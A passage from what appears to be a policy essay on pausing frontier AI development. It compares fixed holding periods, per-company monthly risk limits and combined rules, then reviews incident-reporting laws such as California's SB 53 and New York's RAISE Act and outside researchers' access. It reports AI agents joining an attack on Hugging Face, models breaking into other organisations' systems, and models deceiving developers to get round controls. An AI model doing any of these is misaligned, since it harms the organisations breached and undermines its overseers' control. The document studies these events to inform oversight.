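Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) is much more exact. It recommends that a company pause when AI has plausibly helped it make three years of software progress, measured at the 2020 to 2023 pace, in 18 months or less. The company could resume once it had the protections listed in the paper, including security against theft backed by a foreign state and an outside body that approves its most important decisions.

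Even a threshold this exact could lead to a dispute. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's pace is close to Forethought's trigger but has a wide margin of error, so Anthropic could use it to argue that it was still well short of the trigger, and critics could use it to argue that Anthropic had passed the trigger long ago.

Basing the holding period on findings favours companies that can afford large research teams and that control the evidence. It also lets people who oppose any further step block it by adding another question whenever someone answers the last one. Regulators could limit both problems by publishing the questions, the pass marks and the names of the judges before the hold begins.

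### A monthly limit on risk

Lifland and colleagues would prefer a system with no fixed period. The government would instead limit the risk of existential catastrophe that each company could run, for example to 1 per cent a month. Several outside organisations, with the same access as employees, would estimate the risk from a company's plans for the coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. A company might wait only a few weeks if it had strong evidence of safety, or years if it did not.

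The 1 per cent figure comes from an example in which slowing down cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 75 per cent to about 40 per cent while the United States stays ahead of China. If three companies each run a 1 per cent risk every month for 18 months, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42 per cent. Lifland and colleagues call the 1 per cent limit enormously high compared with aviation's one in a billion per flight hour, but they think companies might find it extremely difficult to meet while AI is improving itself rapidly.

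Their main argument against simpler rules is that slowing everything down equally adds most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak. They would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable models can help with safety research. They make this argument against a constant limit on the share of computing power that companies spend on research. The table uses made-up numbers to compare an equal slowdown with a minimum hold, assuming that each level of capability would take half as long to reach as the one before.

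| Level | Time with no rule | If everything takes three times as long | With a 12-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 36 months (24 gained) | 12 months (none gained) |
| 2 | 6 months | 18 months (12 gained) | 12 months (6 gained) |
| 3 | 3 months | 9 months (6 gained) | 12 months (9 gained) |

The uniform slowdown adds more than half of its extra time at the lowest capability level, while the minimum hold adds none there and most at the top. The objection is therefore weaker against a minimum hold than against the rule Lifland and colleagues had in mind. It would be somewhat stronger if better methods kept raising capability while the compute cap stayed fixed, because a twelve-month hold on compute would then delay the higher capability levels by less than the table suggests.

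A risk limit would also give companies a reason to take precautions that a calendar period would not. A company that catches a model trying to pass its own aims on to its successor should withdraw that model and repair its safeguards, and waiting longer is at best part of the right response. A company might also choose a design that was safer but ten times less efficient if this lowered its assessed risk.

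The weakness of a period set by findings is that it relies on the assessors' judgement. Lifland and colleagues admit that it is difficult to build an institution that can resist pressure from the companies, and that bias in its judgements would be hard to prove. Cheating on a compute limit is easier to expose, and so is ending a holding period before a fixed date.

One assessor's opinion could decide whether a company has to slow down. For example, if four assessors with equal weight put its monthly risk of catastrophe at 0.5, 1, 1 and 3 per cent, the average is about 1.4 per cent and the company must do so. If the highest estimate dropped to 1 per cent, the average would fall below 0.9 per cent and the company could proceed. A year without a catastrophe would do little to show who was right, because such a year has an 89 per cent chance if the true risk is 1 per cent a month and a 69 per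 cent chance if it is 3 per cent.

Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their system needs more preparation than the alternatives and would start with rules that are easier to enforce. A government could therefore start with fixed holds and move to risk limits if the assessors proved reliable.

### A combined rule on the ladder

Regulators don't have to choose only one of these rules. On the three-level ladder, they might combine them as follows, using invented numbers:

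- Level 1 lasts at least 12 months and level 2 at least 18.
- Before the next level opens, customers must have used models at the current level in two billion monitored sessions.
- After a company reports a serious incident, the next level stays closed for at least 90 days, and until investigators have explained the cause.

The table assumes that level 1 opens on 1 January of Year 1 and that, in the case with an incident, investigators finish within the 90 days.

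| What happens at level 1 | Sessions reach two billion | Level 2 opens | Earliest opening of level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release on 1 May, 10 million sessions a day | 17 November, Year 1 | 1 January, Year 2 | 1 July, Year 3 |
| Release on 1 May, 5 million sessions a day | 5 June, Year 2 | 5 June, Year 2 | 5 December, Year 3 |
| Release on 1 August, 10 million sessions a day | 17 February, Year 2 | 17 February, Year 2 | 17 August, Year 3 |
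| As in the first row, with a serious incident reported on 1 December | 17 November, Year 1 | 1 March, Year 2 | 1 September, Year 3 |

Because the rule sets minimums for both time and use, a developer could not reach level 2 before January by giving away free sessions, nor could it get there just by waiting while few people used the model. Catching harms that develop slowly would still require a separate long study of the same users.

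Each hold could be longer than the last, much as the gaps between releases grow in nelsondp's proposal and waits lengthen from 10 days to 90 in Wang's plan. This would put more of the time at the later steps, where Lifland and colleagues want it, and nobody would need to know in advance which level will be dangerous.

The 90-day extension covers the 69 days OpenAI took to understand what its agents were doing. But it also gives companies a reason to hide incidents. If a hidden incident has a chance p of coming to light, hiding it shortens the expected delay unless the extension for unreported incidents is longer than 90/p days. With a one in four chance of discovery, that extension would have to be more than 360 days. Regulators could also promise that reporting a near miss would never lengthen a hold, because they need those reports most.

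Whoever sets the period would also have to decide which companies to delay after an incident. If only the company responsible had to wait, its rivals would overtake it, which would make hiding an incident more tempting. If every company had to wait, they would have a reason to monitor one another's safety, but perhaps also to help hide one another's incidents.

An emergency exception could be as narrow as the one in Wang's proposal, which covers a single named model. A compute cap would rarely delay an urgent repair, because companies can usually patch a model with a little further training, and a new frontier run takes months anyway. Forethought suggests a broader exception, letting a company exceed its own speed limit if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Most companies probably think their rivals are less careful than they are, so someone else would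 have to decide whether a competitor meets that test.

### Who hears about incidents

All these rules depend on regulators hearing about what goes wrong. Reporting laws in the United States are new, and California's was the first to apply. SB 53, as passed by the California Legislature, requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a new office to enforce it, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) gives the penalties.

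| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for a report | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services (urgent cases go to the police or another suitable authority) | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
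| What the public gets | Anonymous yearly summary, starting in 2027 | Yearly report on AI safety |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $3 million for repeat violations |

California may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outside researchers cannot request them. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Regulators could use these summaries to learn about models that the public has never used, but only officials with a specific need to know may read them.

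In the European Union, information about incidents goes to the European AI Office. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the AI Act allows the EU to share confidential information with other countries that sign confidentiality agreements. That would matter for a hold covering several countries, since an incident in one could be a reason to extend the hold in all of them.

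### How reporting worked in 2026

California's reporting law failed its first big test, the Hugging Face hack. In August a state emergency official told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law also did not cover later incidents in which models from Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems. A regulator who relied on mandatory reports during a hold would not have learned of any of these break-ins from them.

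Arnold and Llerena had explained in July why this might happen. Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the incident shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Investigators might need a detailed report to decide whether those conditions apply, but the law requires little more than a date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description.

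New York's shorter deadline won't solve this, because the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way. Which events companies must report matters more than how quickly they report them. OpenAI's staff first noticed their agents' odd behaviour in late May. If the law had covered such warnings, OpenAI would have had to report the behaviour by about mid-June even under California's 15-day deadline, several weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena recommend that companies report unexpected behaviour and security failures before anyone is harmed, and that agencies be able to change the list of reportable events as they learn.

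Most of what the public knows came from voluntary disclosure. OpenAI published its own account, and its staff revealed more at a security conference in August (Fortune, 2026). That month OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, still see the law as a critical first step because it was meant to produce evidence for later laws. They say California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

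An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires independent audits of AI companies' safety practices, which no other American jurisdiction does, according to Dunne (2026). Auditors could find incidents that a company had missed or decided not to report.

### Access and computing power for outsiders

After the hack, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, investigate on its terms. They could examine 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, about a quarter of the time between the first stray note and OpenAI's discovery of what its agents had done. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the message board and 700 had joined the attack. They could not determine whether OpenAI could catch the next such incident sooner,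 which is what a regulator would care about most.

A legal right of access would let regulators set the scope instead. Researchers who try in good faith to make a model misbehave would also need protection from lawsuits and from losing their accounts, since companies' terms of use often forbid such testing. Employees are another source of evidence, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments to California's SB 53 had narrowed the group of people who qualify for protection.

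Access is of limited use to researchers who can't afford large experiments. SB 53 set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing service, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, but a planned service doesn't help researchers during a hold. Lifland and colleagues suggest a quicker source. Companies would have to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research and publish the results, or donate that share to outside nonprofits. The minimum would start at about 5 per cent, with a goal of 25. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's spending, 5 per cent of that company's compute would be worth nearly $500 million a quarter.
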